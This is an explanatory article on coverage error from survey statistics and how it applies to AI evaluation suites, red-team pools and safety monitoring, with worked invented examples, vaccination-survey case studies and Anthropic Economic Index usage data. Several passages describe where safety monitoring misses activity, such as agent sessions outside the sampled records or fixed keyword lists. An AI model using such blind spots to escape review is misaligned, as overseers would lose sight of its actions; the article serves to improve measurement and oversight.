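# Coverage error in AI evaluation and monitoring when usage changes quickly

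## What is coverage error, and how does it apply to AI testing?

Coverage error is a mismatch between the group a study sets out to describe and the list from which it draws its sample. A pollster who dials only landlines cannot reach people who have only a mobile phone, however many landlines he calls. The term comes from survey statistics, but the problem also arises in AI testing. Companies and researchers use test tasks, attacks by recruited testers, and samples of recorded conversations to draw conclusions about how an AI model behaves in general use. That use keeps changing. Software that once only answered typed questions now also writes programs, operates browsers and runs inside other companies' products. Tests and records that suited earlier use may leave out much of current use.

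### Populations, frames and samples

A survey's *target population* is everything that its result should describe. The surveyor picks a set of units, called the *sample*, from a *sampling frame*, which Lohr's *Coverage and Sampling* defines as "a list, map, or other specification of units in the population". A unit can be a person, a household or a firm, and in AI testing it can be a task or a conversation.

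The online textbook chapter *Total Survey Error framework* gives the example of a firm that wants to know the mean earnings of its ten employees. Its personnel department has a list of ten names, but the list is out of date. It omits Jonas and Clara, who have joined the firm (*undercoverage*), and still includes Luis and Lina, who have left (*overcoverage*). Mean earnings are 1,515 on the list and 1,475 among the actual staff, so the estimate from the list is 40 too high.

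The difference of 40 understates the error from leaving out the new employees. Without the two leavers, the eight people who are both on the list and in the firm average about 1,569, which is 94 above the true figure. Omitting the new employees, who average only 1,100, raises the list's mean, but the leavers, who average 1,300, happened to bring it part of the way back down. Where undercoverage is the concern, *coverage bias* is the difference between the average in the covered part of the target population and the average in the whole of it, here 94. The *uncovered share* is the fraction of the target population that the frame leaves out, here two employees in ten.

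A list can also include the same person twice. If a clerk had entered Paul, the best-paid employee, under two spellings, he would have double the chance of selection and the list's mean would rise to 1,577. Survey texts use different terms for this. The University of Michigan glossary entry *Coverage error* uses "overcoverage" for duplicate listing and "out-of-scope" for people like Luis and Lina.

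Missing units cause the most trouble. A surveyor who calls Luis learns that he has left, and may well notice that Paul is listed twice, but no sample from the list can reveal that Clara is missing. *Survey Coverage* (1990), a US government report by the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology, gives this as the reason for concern and adds that researchers tend to assume the missing units resemble the listed ones. Often they do not, because units go missing for a reason, and a common reason is that they are new. The report describes a study of all 12,983 unemployment-insurance accounts that Florida assigned to employers in three months of 1984. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses the file of such accounts as a sampling frame for its business surveys. The median delay between a firm becoming liable for the insurance and appearing on the file was 120 days. A study in New York found the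 same delay, and 93% of the businesses in that study had fewer than ten employees. At any moment, then, the file lacked many of the youngest firms, most of them very small.

### Coverage error among the other survey errors

Survey researchers treat coverage error as part of the *total survey error* framework, which describes how a survey's final figure can go wrong. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) summarises the version from a 2009 textbook by Robert Groves and co-authors. It divides errors into errors of representation, which concern whether respondents reflect the target population, and errors of measurement, which concern whether their answers capture what the researcher wants to know.

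Suppose the firm interviews eight of the ten people on its list. There are 45 possible groups of eight, each with its own mean, and the random part of *sampling error* comes from which group the firm happens to interview. It shrinks as the sample grows and vanishes when the firm interviews all ten. Coverage error does not change, because a complete count of the list still gives 1,515.

*Nonresponse error* occurs when people in the sample who refuse to answer or cannot be reached differ from those who do answer. The Federal Committee's report counts this as a kind of coverage error. The total survey error framework separates the two, which is useful because the surveyor can try again with people who refuse but cannot contact Clara without her name. Measurement error is separate from both and can occur even with a perfect list, for example if Mia misremembers her pay or the question asks for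 gross earnings when the firm wants net.

Researchers often try to correct an unbalanced sample by giving some answers more weight. In the textbook example, one sample of eight has five women and three men, although the staff is half women and half men. Weighting the sexes equally moves the sample's mean earnings from 1,506 to 1,512, which is closer to the list's mean of 1,515 but further from the staff's mean of 1,475. The weights corrected a chance imbalance in the sample, but they could not account for the low earnings of two people who were not on the list.

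### How telephone surveys lost part of their population

The best-documented case of a population leaving its sampling frame is Americans' move from landlines to mobile phones. For some thirty years, survey organisations relied on random-digit dialling, which generates telephone numbers at random and so needs no directory. Hu, Pierannunzi and Balluz (2011) explain in *Integrating a Multimode Design Into a National Random-Digit–Dialed Telephone Survey* that the procedure excluded the exchanges that serve mobile phones. The exclusion hardly mattered while nearly every household had a landline.

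The National Health Interview Survey, an official US survey that normally interviews people in their homes, has asked about household telephones since 2003. Early that year, 2.9% of adults lived in homes with mobile phones and no landline. By the second half of 2005 the figure was 7.8%, according to Blumberg and Luke in *Wireless Substitution*, and most major survey organisations still left mobile numbers out of random-digit dialling. The mobile-only share of households was 24.5% in late 2009 (Hu and colleagues) and passed half in the second half of 2016, at 50.8% (Pressman, 2017, *More Than Half of Americans Have Cut Landline Phone Service*). Among adults, it reached 65.8% in late 2020 (Blumberg and Luke, 2021, *Wireless Substitution*) and 76.0% in late 2023 (Blumberg and Luke, 2024, *Wireless Substitution*). Small changes between years mean little, because some figures count adults and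 others households, and the survey changed its questionnaire in 2019 and interviewed mostly by telephone for much of 2020, but the overall rise is far too large to be explained by these differences.

The people who gave up landlines first were not a cross-section of the country. In late 2005, 17.8% of adults aged 18 to 24 lived in mobile-only homes, against 1.2% of those aged 65 or over, and renters were five times as likely to do so as owners. Their habits differed too. *Inclusion of mobile telephone numbers into an ongoing population health survey*, an Australian study, quotes US figures on people who had taken five or more drinks in a day at least once in the past year: 30.5% of adults in mobile-only homes and 17.5% of those with landlines. (Australia's own landline frames covered 96% of the population in 1997 and 85% in 2009.)

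Hu and colleagues report that leaving out mobile-only adults significantly biased 9 of 16 key health indicators in pilot studies for the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, a US telephone survey with about 400,000 interviews a year. The other seven were not significantly biased, even though the same people were missing. Coverage bias depends on the share of people left out and on how much they differ from those covered on the particular question, so the same gap can bias some results without biasing others. The Federal Committee's report describes a similar argument about the underground economy, made in 1984 by an analyst named McDonald. McDonald argued that the existence of an underground economy did not by itself prove official statistics wrong, and that critics had to show how the hidden activity related to what each statistic measured.

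The survey began interviewing mobile-only adults alongside its landline sample in 2009 and added mobile numbers to its sampling frame in 2011. Estimates of smoking then rose. *Cigarette smoking prevalence in US counties* adjusts for race, marital status and education and still finds higher prevalence in the 2011 sample than in the 2010 one, contrary to the recent trend. The wider frame probably brought in smokers whom earlier interviewers could not have reached.

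Two features of the case carry over to AI. First, the landline frame covered fewer households as people gave up their landlines, even though it still listed landlines as well as before. Second, the evidence of this gap came from a different survey, which sent interviewers to people's homes. The landline surveys could not have measured the gap, however many interviews they conducted.

### Evaluation suites, red-team pools and safety monitoring

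A language model is a program that produces text in reply to a *prompt*, the text it receives. People use it in several *settings*. In a chat app, a person types a question and reads the answer. A developer's software can also send prompts to the model through an *API* (application programming interface) and use the replies in another product, such as a customer-service page. Users of that product may not know which model they are dealing with. An *agent* is a model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, files or a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer). For example, a coding agent asked to fix a program may read dozens of files, edit some of them and run the edited program before it reports back.

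Much of the evidence about how models behave comes from three sources. An *evaluation suite* is a fixed collection of tests, including public benchmarks and a company's private safety tests. A *red-team pool* is the people or programs that a developer recruits to search for a model's failures, together with the scenarios they try. *Safety monitoring* means checking a deployed model's activity for misuse or misbehaviour. The survey terms apply to all three, but applying them takes some care.

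| Instrument | Unit | Frame | Population that readers take it to describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation suite | A task or prompt | The tasks that the suite's builders wrote or collected | All tasks that users give the model |
| Red-team pool | One attempt to make the model fail | The recruits, and the scenarios and tools open to them | All attempts that anyone will make after release |
| Safety monitoring | A conversation or an agent's run | The activity records that the monitor can read | Everything the deployed model does |

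In an evaluation suite, the frame and the sample are often the same, because testers run every task on the list. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) includes Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 tasks for agents that work in a terminal, in its reanalysis. Running all 89 tasks is like interviewing everyone on the personnel list. It eliminates the error from sampling tasks, but the 89 may not resemble the work that people give to agents.

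Unlike surveys, red teams aim to find failures, and a failure they find is real whatever their sampling frame. Coverage matters when they find none, or when someone quotes their attack success rate as though it applied to real-world use. Results from English speakers testing a chat window support few conclusions about attacks in other languages, or about instructions that an attacker hides in a web page for an agent to read.

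The choice of unit matters most in monitoring. One person may hold a hundred conversations in a month, and one agent task may involve hundreds of calls to the model. A sample of calls will therefore consist largely of calls from heavy users and long agent runs, whereas a sample of users counts each person equally. Both samples are legitimate, but they represent different populations. Records may also include a company's own test traffic, which is overcoverage, and a test suite may contain duplicates, such as the same question in five near-identical wordings.

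### Choosing the target population

Whether any of these frames is good depends on the target population. The Federal Committee's report puts defining that population before building any frame, and gives an example of how a small change in wording can matter. Legislation once proposed a consumer price index for "the elderly", first defined as retired people aged 62 and over, and later as everyone aged 62 and over. The two definitions could have required different sampling frames, at different cost.

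For AI, there are at least four possible target populations. The easiest to study is present use, because records of it exist. A company deciding whether to release a model cares more about use after release, say over the following six months, which nobody can list yet. Claims about jobs and productivity concern all human work, including tasks nobody has yet given to an AI. Messing notes that economists already use benchmarks of programming, law and health for such estimates. A safety team may want to weight each use by the harm a failure could do, so that a rare request for help with a weapon counts for more than a thousand requests for recipes.

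The uncovered share depends on which uses a company wants to measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company can read only its chat records, and that of every 100 uses today, 70 come through chat, 20 through the API and 10 through agents. The records miss 30% of current use. If agents grow to 30 in 100 within six months of release and chat shrinks to 50, the records will miss 50%. If the company instead weights today's uses by the harm a failure would do, and judges that a failure by an agent does ten times the harm of any other, the uncovered share is 63%. The company cannot calculate the uncovered share of all human work from chat records, and would have to start from an inventory of the tasks people do in their jobs.

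The claim that a test suite "covers real use" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which use. The Federal Committee's report suggests separating the parts of a population that nobody could observe from those that are only out of reach in practice. Nobody can observe future uses at the time of testing, whereas another company's private records might become available through money, law or co-operation. The committee also thought it should no longer be acceptable to publish any research without stating its exclusions, and an AI developer could state them in a paragraph.

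### Adapting the framework to online records and language models

Before anyone applied total survey error to language models, Sen and colleagues adapted it to the posts, searches and page views that people leave online. They call these records *digital traces*, and the name TED-On is short for a total error framework for such traces on online platforms. A researcher who studies Twitter posts to learn what American voters think of the president is using the platform as a sampling frame. Even if the researcher has every post, and so no sampling error, the data leave out voters who never joined Twitter and include automated accounts that belong to no voter. Sen and colleagues call this mismatch between the platform's users and the target population *platform coverage error*.

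A separate category, *platform affordances error*, covers measurement problems caused by a platform's design. A limit of 280 characters changes how people write, and a platform that offers only a "like" button discourages dissent. As the framework acknowledges, this error can be hard to separate from coverage error, because a researcher cannot distinguish someone who posts nothing relevant because of the design from someone who never joined. An analyst comparing chat with coding agents has the same difficulty. Requests may be worded differently because the products encourage different wording or because different people use them, and the records alone may not show which.

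TED-On also covers errors that arise when researchers search a platform for relevant material. A search for "Trump" returns remarks about playing a trump card and misses posts that refer only to "the president". Researchers can filter out the false matches later, but they cannot recover the missed posts without collecting the data again. The words people use also change over time. Sen and colleagues cite work by Zeynep Tufekci, who found that Twitter users kept discussing a topic after they had stopped using its hashtag. A company that uses a fixed list of words to select AI conversations for review has the same problem, and its counts of a behaviour could fall while the behaviour continued.

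TED-On suits monitoring, which works from records of what people did, while Messing's framework, *Total Evaluation Error*, suits evaluation suites. A test score depends on incidental choices about which questions to ask, how to word the prompt, and which model to use as a *judge*, meaning a language model that marks another model's answers. Messing varies these choices systematically and uses a statistical model to estimate how much each contributes to the uncertainty of the final score. In one application, three judges marked 141 prompt-and-answer pairs from AILuminate, a safety benchmark covering 12 hazard categories. Differences among the judges account for 43.8% of the variance, and differences in how they treat particular items account for another 16.7%. Prompt wording contributes less than 0.5%, so a tester with money to spend would do better to add judges before adding wordings.

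The method also reveals false precision. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, Messing simulated replacing the full panel of judges and wordings with a single judge and a single prompt. With 2,000 comparisons, the 95% confidence intervals contained the panel's value only 78% of the time. Smaller samples did better, because more data narrowed the interval around one judge's opinion. Statisticians also call the percentage of intervals that contain the target value "coverage", but this is unrelated to sampling frames. As with coverage error, a bigger sample doesn't help, but the cause here is measurement, and averaging over several judges and wordings reduces the problem.

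The uncertainty in a benchmark score also depends on the choice of target. Terminal-Bench's published intervals cover performance on its 89 tasks, so they reflect only the variation between repeated runs. They don't overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of models that are next to each other in the ranking. Messing calculated intervals for performance on tasks of that kind, which meant also allowing for other tasks that might have been in the benchmark and for different *harnesses*, the software that gives an agent its instructions and tools. With those intervals, all 16 pairs overlapped.

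The framework's statistics generalise from the items in a suite to others that the same process might have produced. Messing says they cannot show whether the items represent what the test is supposed to measure. The paper's example is a toxicity benchmark without coded hate speech, which yields a precise but incomplete result. Messing calls this coverage error, though a survey researcher might hesitate over the label. In an opinion poll, the people are the sample and the questions are the measuring instrument, so a questionnaire that skips part of its subject has a measurement problem. In an AI evaluation, the items are both the sample and the instrument. When the score is supposed to describe how a model handles the prompts that people send, each item stands for some of those prompts, so a missing category is undercoverage in the ordinary sense. Finding the gap takes outside data, such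 as a collection of the coded abuse that people write, because rerunning the benchmark with more judges would not reveal it.

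## How large can the error become, and why does more data not remove it?

The size of coverage bias follows from simple arithmetic. The population average is a weighted mix of the covered and uncovered parts:

population average = (1 − uncovered share) × covered average + uncovered share × uncovered average

Subtracting this from the covered average gives the bias:

covered average − population average = uncovered share × (covered average − uncovered average)

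For the firm with the outdated personnel list, this is 0.2 × (1,569 − 1,100), or about 94.

There is no bias if either factor is zero. This happens when the frame is complete, or when the missing units have the same average as the covered ones, even if many are missing. *Weighting a Census as a Non-Probability Sample* (2026) applies the formula to Uruguay's 2023 census, where neither condition held. The census takers missed people mostly in vulnerable groups, whose circumstances differ from those of the people they counted.

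The first factor is usually easier to measure. The US Census Bureau's *Coverage Rates Definitions* describes dividing a survey's estimate of a group's size by an independent estimate. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology put the undercoverage of Hispanic males aged 14 and over in one major labour survey at 23%. A head count cannot measure how much the missing men's employment rate differed from that of the others, but every 10 points of difference would put the group's estimated rate off by 2.3 points.

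A failure rate must lie between 0% and 100%, so the bias in its estimate can never exceed the uncovered share. But when failures are rare, even a small bias can be large relative to the estimate. Suppose a frame covers 99% of a model's use and the failure rate there is 0.1%. If the model fails in 10% of the remaining uses, the overall rate is 0.199%, almost twice the estimate.

### When use outside the frame grows faster

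Suppose people have 90 million chats and 10 million agent sessions a month with a company's model. The model fails in 0.1% of chats and 0.5% of agent sessions. Chats grow by 2% a month and agent sessions by 15%. The company samples only chats. The numbers are invented, and the two failure rates stay fixed for now.

| Month | Chats (millions) | Agent sessions (millions) | Uncovered share | Estimate from chats | True failure rate |
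|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0 | 10.0 | 10.0% | 0.10% | 0.14% |
| 6 | 101.4 | 23.1 | 18.6% | 0.10% | 0.17% |
| 12 | 114.1 | 53.5 | 31.9% | 0.10% | 0.23% |
| 18 | 128.5 | 123.8 | 49.1% | 0.10% | 0.30% |
| 24 | 144.8 | 286.3 | 66.4% | 0.10% | 0.37% |

At the start, the bias is 0.1 × (0.1% − 0.5%), or −0.04 percentage points. A year later it is −0.13 points, but the estimate has not changed because nothing about chats has changed. The model now fails about 382,000 times a month, while applying the chat rate to all 168 million uses would give an estimate of 168,000 failures.

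The bias grows because agent sessions are growing faster than chats. Each month the ratio of agent sessions to chats rises by a factor of 1.15/1.02, or about 1.13. If both grew by 15%, the uncovered share would stay at 10% and the bias at −0.04 points, however large the totals became. But with these failure rates the true figure can approach 0.5% and never exceed it, so the estimate can be at most 0.4 points too low.

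Sampling more chats makes the estimate more precise but no closer to the true rate. In month 0, a random sample of 10,000 chats would contain about ten failures and give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.05% to 0.18%, which includes the true rate of 0.14%. A million chats would give an interval of 0.094% to 0.106%, which excludes the true rate, and reading every chat would give exactly 0.1%.

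Sampling both settings once would not solve the problem for long. A company that did so in month 0 would correctly find 0.14%, but a year later that figure would be 0.09 percentage points too low, because the company's sampling frame included no use after month 0.

### When failure rates change too

Now suppose the company improves the model over the year, and the failure rate falls by a fifth in both settings, to 0.08% for chats and 0.4% for agents. The company's estimate falls from 0.10% to 0.08%, but the true overall rate rises from 0.14% to 0.18% because a much larger share of use is now in the riskier setting.

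An analyst can separate the effects of the two causes. The change in the mix of use adds 0.079 points, which is the growth in the agents' share (21.9 percentage points) multiplied by the average gap between the two failure rates over the year (0.36 points). The change in failure rates subtracts 0.037 points, which is the sum of each setting's improvement multiplied by its average share of use. The net rise is 0.042 points. Using averages avoids an arbitrary choice about which change to apply first. Applying the change in mix first would attribute 0.088 points to the mix, while applying the change in failure rates first would attribute 0.070 points to it.

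Agents might instead become less reliable as people gave them harder work. If their failure rate doubled to 1% while the chat rate stayed at 0.1%, the true rate after a year would be 0.39%. About 0.14 percentage points of the increase would come from the change in the mix and 0.10 from the agents' higher failure rate, and neither would appear in the chat sample. The company can measure the mix by counting sessions without reading them, but it has to examine some agent sessions to learn the agents' failure rate.

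### Meng's identity

The formula above compares a covered part with an uncovered part. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived a version for any set of records, however someone came by them:

recorded average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here *f* is the fraction of the population on record and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome across the population. Meng calls the remaining term, ρ, the *data defect correlation*. It is the correlation, across the population, between the outcome and a variable that is 1 for members on record and 0 for everyone else. If people with high values are more likely to leave a record, ρ is positive and the recorded average is too high.

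The error equals the covariance between being recorded and the outcome, divided by *f*. That covariance is the correlation between the two multiplied by both standard deviations. The recording variable is 1 for a fraction *f* of cases and 0 for the rest, so its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)), and dividing that by *f* gives √((1 − f)/f). The error is therefore the correlation times √((1 − f)/f) times the standard deviation of the outcome. This result is exact and needs no assumption about chance, as long as the recorded values are correct.

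For a company that reads every chat and no agent session, Meng's identity gives the same −0.04 points as the coverage formula. But in general, ρ reflects every reason a record might be missing, including refusals and chance in sampling, so a large value may not be due to the frame.

In a simple random sample, ρ differs from zero only by chance, and its typical size is about one divided by the square root of the population. For a population of 100 million that is 0.0001. Records that people or products generate for their own reasons come with no such guarantee, and Meng asks how many randomly chosen units would give an equally accurate average. The answer is approximately

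effective sample size = f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ²

If 1 million records come from a population of 100 million and the correlation is 0.005, the first factor is 1/99 and the second is 40,000. An estimate from those records is therefore about as accurate as one from a random sample of 404.

Even a correlation of 0.005 can produce a noticeable error. Suppose the population splits evenly on a yes-or-no question, and 0.95% of the people who would say yes leave a record, against 1.05% of those who would say no. The records will show 47.5% for yes, an error of 2.5 points, while the textbook margin of error for a million random records is 0.1 points. Meng found a correlation of about this size in a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election, in which Donald Trump's supporters were slightly less likely to report their preference. The more voters a state had, the further Trump's actual share tended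 to fall outside the survey's confidence interval. Meng calls this the *Big Data Paradox*, "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found a similar pattern in a 2024 election poll, where the states with bigger samples had bigger errors.

In the invented example, reading all 90 million chats in month 0 gives an estimate of the overall failure rate about as accurate as one from a random sample of 8,700 sessions across both settings. A year later, reading all 114 million chats gives an estimate about as accurate as one from 1,400 random sessions.

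The figure of 0.005 needs checking before it is applied to rare failures, because Meng also shows that the possible range of ρ depends on how common the outcome is. If 0.14% of sessions fail and the company records 1% of sessions, ρ cannot fall below about −0.0038. At that limit the records contain no failures, and they estimate the failure rate about as accurately as a random sample of 700 sessions would. A random sample of that size would contain only one failure on average, and often none.

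A large data set can still be the better choice. Meng compares administrative records that cover 80% of the population with a 1% survey that has a 60% response rate. The records give the more accurate average unless their correlation is more than about 26 times the survey's. If they cover only half the population, the factor drops to 13. Nobody can calculate the correlation from the records alone, because they contain only what was recorded. The older measure of effective sample size does not help. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that it allows for uneven weights but not for the selection bias that remains after weighting.

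### The vaccination surveys of 2021

Researchers had an unusual chance to calculate that correlation during Covid-19 vaccination, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published counts of first doses that they could check surveys against. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) compared three surveys of American adults. Delphi-Facebook recruited active Facebook users and had about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse had about 75,000 in each round, and a panel run by Axios and the polling firm Ipsos had about 1,000.

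By May 2021 the Facebook survey overestimated vaccination by 17 percentage points, and Household Pulse overestimated it by 14. The small panel's estimate was 4.2 points too high in mid-May, but its confidence intervals contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 rounds. In April the Facebook survey's effective sample size was below 10. These results depend on the CDC's count, which had reporting delays, so Bradley and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming the count was wrong by 5% or 10%.

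Part of the error came from the sampling frames. Household Pulse could contact only the households for which the bureau had a mobile number or email address, about 81% of those on its address file. Ipsos recruited its panel by post and gave tablets and internet access to people who had neither. When Bradley and colleagues dropped the 21 people without home internet from one round, the panel's estimate rose by half a point, away from the true figure.

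Coverage cannot plausibly explain all of this error. Household Pulse could not reach about 19% of households. By the bias formula, the vaccination rate would have to be about 74 points higher among reachable people than among unreachable people for coverage alone to produce the survey's 14-point overestimate. Much of the error probably came from who chose to answer. The study's correlation combines coverage, nonresponse and measurement, so it is better evidence about large unrepresentative samples in general than about sampling frames.

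*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply in defence of the Facebook survey, accepts that the survey overestimated vaccination. It argues that the sample was so large in order to detect sudden changes, such as a local rise in symptoms, and that the correlation cannot show whether a survey is good at that. The argument holds if the bias is constant, because it then cancels out when one week is compared with the next. But the error for vaccination grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so the survey also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. Its ranking of the states barely agreed with the CDC's in March, but agreed much better by May. An AI company that tracked only the chats in the invented example would have the same problem, because the bias there triples within a year.

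The survey's error could have grown even if its methods did not get worse. Bradley and colleagues note that when vaccination depended on eligibility, it may have had little to do with willingness to answer surveys. Once people could choose whether to get vaccinated, the two could become more closely linked, so the same response habits would produce a larger bias.

Studies from other countries also found large errors. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that India's version of the Facebook survey, with a median sample of 25,000, overestimated vaccination by 37 points on average, while a survey of about 2,700 people was 14 points too high. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found that 29 of 34 surveys in Germany differed significantly from the official rate, 24 of them above it. Small samples can also be inaccurate. Bradley and colleagues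 checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys in the United States, and two of them missed the CDC's figure as well. The Axios-Ipsos panel did better because it recruited people carefully.

### What zero failures can show

Safety tests often find no failures. Statisticians then use the *rule of three*: if *n* independent random trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Any higher rate would probably have produced at least one failure. After 3,000 random chats without a failure, a company can be 95% confident that the rate in chats is below 0.1%.

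The bound applies only to the population the trials came from. Suppose the company goes on to test 300,000 chats and still finds no failures, so the bound for chats falls to 0.001%. If untested agent sessions make up 10% of use and 0.5% of them fail, the overall failure rate is at least 0.05%, or 50 times the bound. Testing more chats would lower the bound but not change the overall failure rate.

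A random sample of all current use would give a valid bound on the overall failure rate, but it could include too few sessions of one type to give a tight bound for that type. Of 3,000 sessions chosen at random, about 300 would be agent sessions. If none of the 3,000 fails, the overall failure rate is probably below 0.1%, but the rate for agent sessions could be as high as 1%.

Other errors can make the bound wrong even within the frame. If a checker detects only half of all failures, this measurement error doubles the bound to 6/*n*. Three thousand rewordings of the same 30 questions are not 3,000 independent trials, so the effective *n* is smaller. And if the company wrote its test prompts instead of sampling them from real chats, the bound applies to other prompts its staff might have written in the same way.

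### Gans's model of uneven performance

A model can also do well on a benchmark and badly in a workplace because the tasks differ. In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) models an organisation that chooses an AI system by its benchmark score and then uses it for the organisation's own tasks. "Jagged" means that AI systems handle some tasks well and other, apparently similar, tasks badly. Gans concludes that the loss from errors in deployment exceeds the loss on the benchmark exactly when the tasks an organisation most often uses the system for are those the system handles worst.

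Suppose a system fails on 2% of letters and 10% of spreadsheets, and a benchmark contains equal numbers of both, for an average failure rate of 6%. An office whose work is 80% spreadsheets and 20% letters will see a failure rate of 8.4%, while one with the reverse mix will see 3.6%. For any set of tasks, the difference between deployment loss and benchmark loss is the sum of each task's loss multiplied by its share of the organisation's work minus its share of the benchmark.

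So "most" has to mean most relative to the benchmark. If the benchmark were 90% letters, its average would be 2.8%. An office with 60% letters and 40% spreadsheets would see 5.2%, even though letters are its most common task and the one the system handles best.

An earlier version, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), offers a possible explanation for uneven performance. It places all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The system has the right answer at points scattered at random along the line and estimates the answers between them as accurately as those points allow. The right answers vary along the line like a random walk (formally, Brownian motion), so the system's expected error is greatest in the middle of long gaps. Users' tasks are spread evenly along the line. Users know how reliable the system is on average but not on the task in front of them.

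Gans compares this to a bridge with alternating 2-metre and 8-metre spans. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge walks 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. With gaps of random length, the effect is stronger, and users experience twice the error calculated from the average gap. Adding known points lowers the error everywhere but leaves this ratio at two.

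The factor of two comes from the assumption that the known points are scattered completely at random. If they were evenly spaced, all the gaps would be equal and the ratio would be one. The factor also assumes that the evaluator counts each gap once, whatever its length. If a benchmark drew its tasks the way users do, its average loss would match theirs. The model is theoretical, and Gans does not estimate the factor for any real system.

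A benchmark could instead overstate the loss in real use, for several reasons. An organisation's work may lie mostly in areas where the system performs well, as with the office that mostly writes letters. The benchmark may contain more hard tasks than people bring to the system. Users may also learn where the system fails and do those tasks themselves. In the earlier version, Gans analyses an ideal user who can see the expected error on each task and relies on the system only when that error is small enough. Such a user gains from a system that would not be worth using on every task. The direction of the gap between a benchmark and real use therefore has to be determined in each case.

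Gans recommends that providers report performance by type of task, so that organisations can reweight the results to match their own work. An office can do this for spreadsheets only if the benchmark includes spreadsheet tasks. Otherwise, there is no spreadsheet result to reweight, and the office would have to test the system on spreadsheets itself.

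## What do usage data show about the shift in AI use, and whom do they leave out?

At the invented company described above, agents' share of use rose from 10% to 32% in a year. Real records show agent use growing much faster than that by some measures and barely present by others. Most of these records belong to AI companies, and every published data set leaves out some products and some people.

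### The Anthropic Economic Index up to March 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a series of reports called the Anthropic Economic Index. Software matches each conversation in a sample of Claude conversations to a task in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupational tasks. The researchers see only totals, not individual conversations. Early reports covered only Claude.ai, the company's chat service, and the September 2025 report was the first to include the API.

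The Index also sorts conversations by how people work with the model. In *automation*, a person hands over a task with little further input. In *augmentation*, the person works towards a result over several exchanges, or uses the model to learn something or check work. The simplest kind of automation, in which a user gives an instruction and takes the result, rose from 27% of Claude.ai use in January 2025 to 39% in August, and automation overtook augmentation. Three months later, according to Anthropic's January 2026 report, this simplest kind had fallen to 32%, and augmentation led again by 52% to 45%. Automation still dominated API traffic.

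The chat figures alone can't show whether people had become more reluctant to delegate, because chat would also look more collaborative if the people who delegated most had moved to another product. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as memory and file creation, encouraged people to collaborate. But its March 2026 report, based on data from 5 to 12 February, also describes a move of that kind. Since August 2025, the share of computing and mathematical tasks had risen by 14% in API traffic and fallen by 18% on Claude.ai.

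The reported 18% fall on Claude.ai is hard to reconcile with the published levels. The January report puts these tasks at 34% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025, down from a peak of 40% in March 2025. The March report puts them at 35% in February, which is not 18% below any of the earlier figures. The rise on the API is easier to follow, as the share grew from 44% in August to 46% in November and was higher still by February.

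The ten most common tasks made up 24% of Claude.ai conversations in November and 19% in February. Anthropic attributes part of the drop to coding work moving to the API and part to a change in who was using the chat service and why. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on their winter break. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% as more casual users signed up. People who had joined a year earlier used 38% of their conversations for personal matters, compared with 44% for the newest users.

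Newcomers also brought tasks from lower-paid work. Anthropic values a task at the average hourly wage of the US workers who do it, and by that measure the average value of a Claude.ai task fell from $49.30 to $47.90. This small drop came largely from simple factual questions, such as those about sports results and the weather, which the measure also assigns an occupation's wage. Almost every task in the February sample had appeared in an earlier one. Over those three months the proportions changed far more than the list of tasks, so a tester who kept the old list would have covered nearly all the tasks but in outdated proportions.

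The ten most common tasks made up 28% of API traffic in August, 32% in November and 33% in February. Two kinds of automated work at least doubled their share between November and February: sales outreach, such as researching leads and drafting cold emails, and monitoring markets or proposing trades. Yet automation as a whole fell sharply in the API data, possibly because the sample now contained a lot of traffic from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which people often direct interactively. If so, the average could have fallen even if no business automated less.

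Claude Code also complicates the count, because it splits a coding job into many small API calls and the Index labels each call as a task. A job that would have been one conversation on Claude.ai can become dozens of API records, spread across several task categories.

### Why the June 2026 report changed its instruments

By June 2026, Anthropic had concluded that "chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people are using AI". A year earlier, most Claude use had been conversation. Claude Code and Cowork, an agent for general office work, had since grown quickly, and many sessions had become long tasks in which people typed little. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic added a classifier that labels what a session produced, such as a document, an explanation or an app, and a survey that asks users about their work. It also replaced the seven-day samples used in every earlier report with continuous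 sampling.

A sampling frame of seven days leaves out the rest of the year. It includes a weekend, so it captures the rise in personal use from about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, but it cannot represent seasonal changes. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and a week in February would have missed that increase. The drop in coursework between November and February is also seasonal, since the November week fell in term and the February week partly in the holidays.

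The new classifier allowed a comparison of how people made the same kind of output in different settings. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. A reviewer who reads what people type would therefore have 13 messages to judge in the median chat or Cowork conversation but only one in the median Claude Code session, although the requests were similar.

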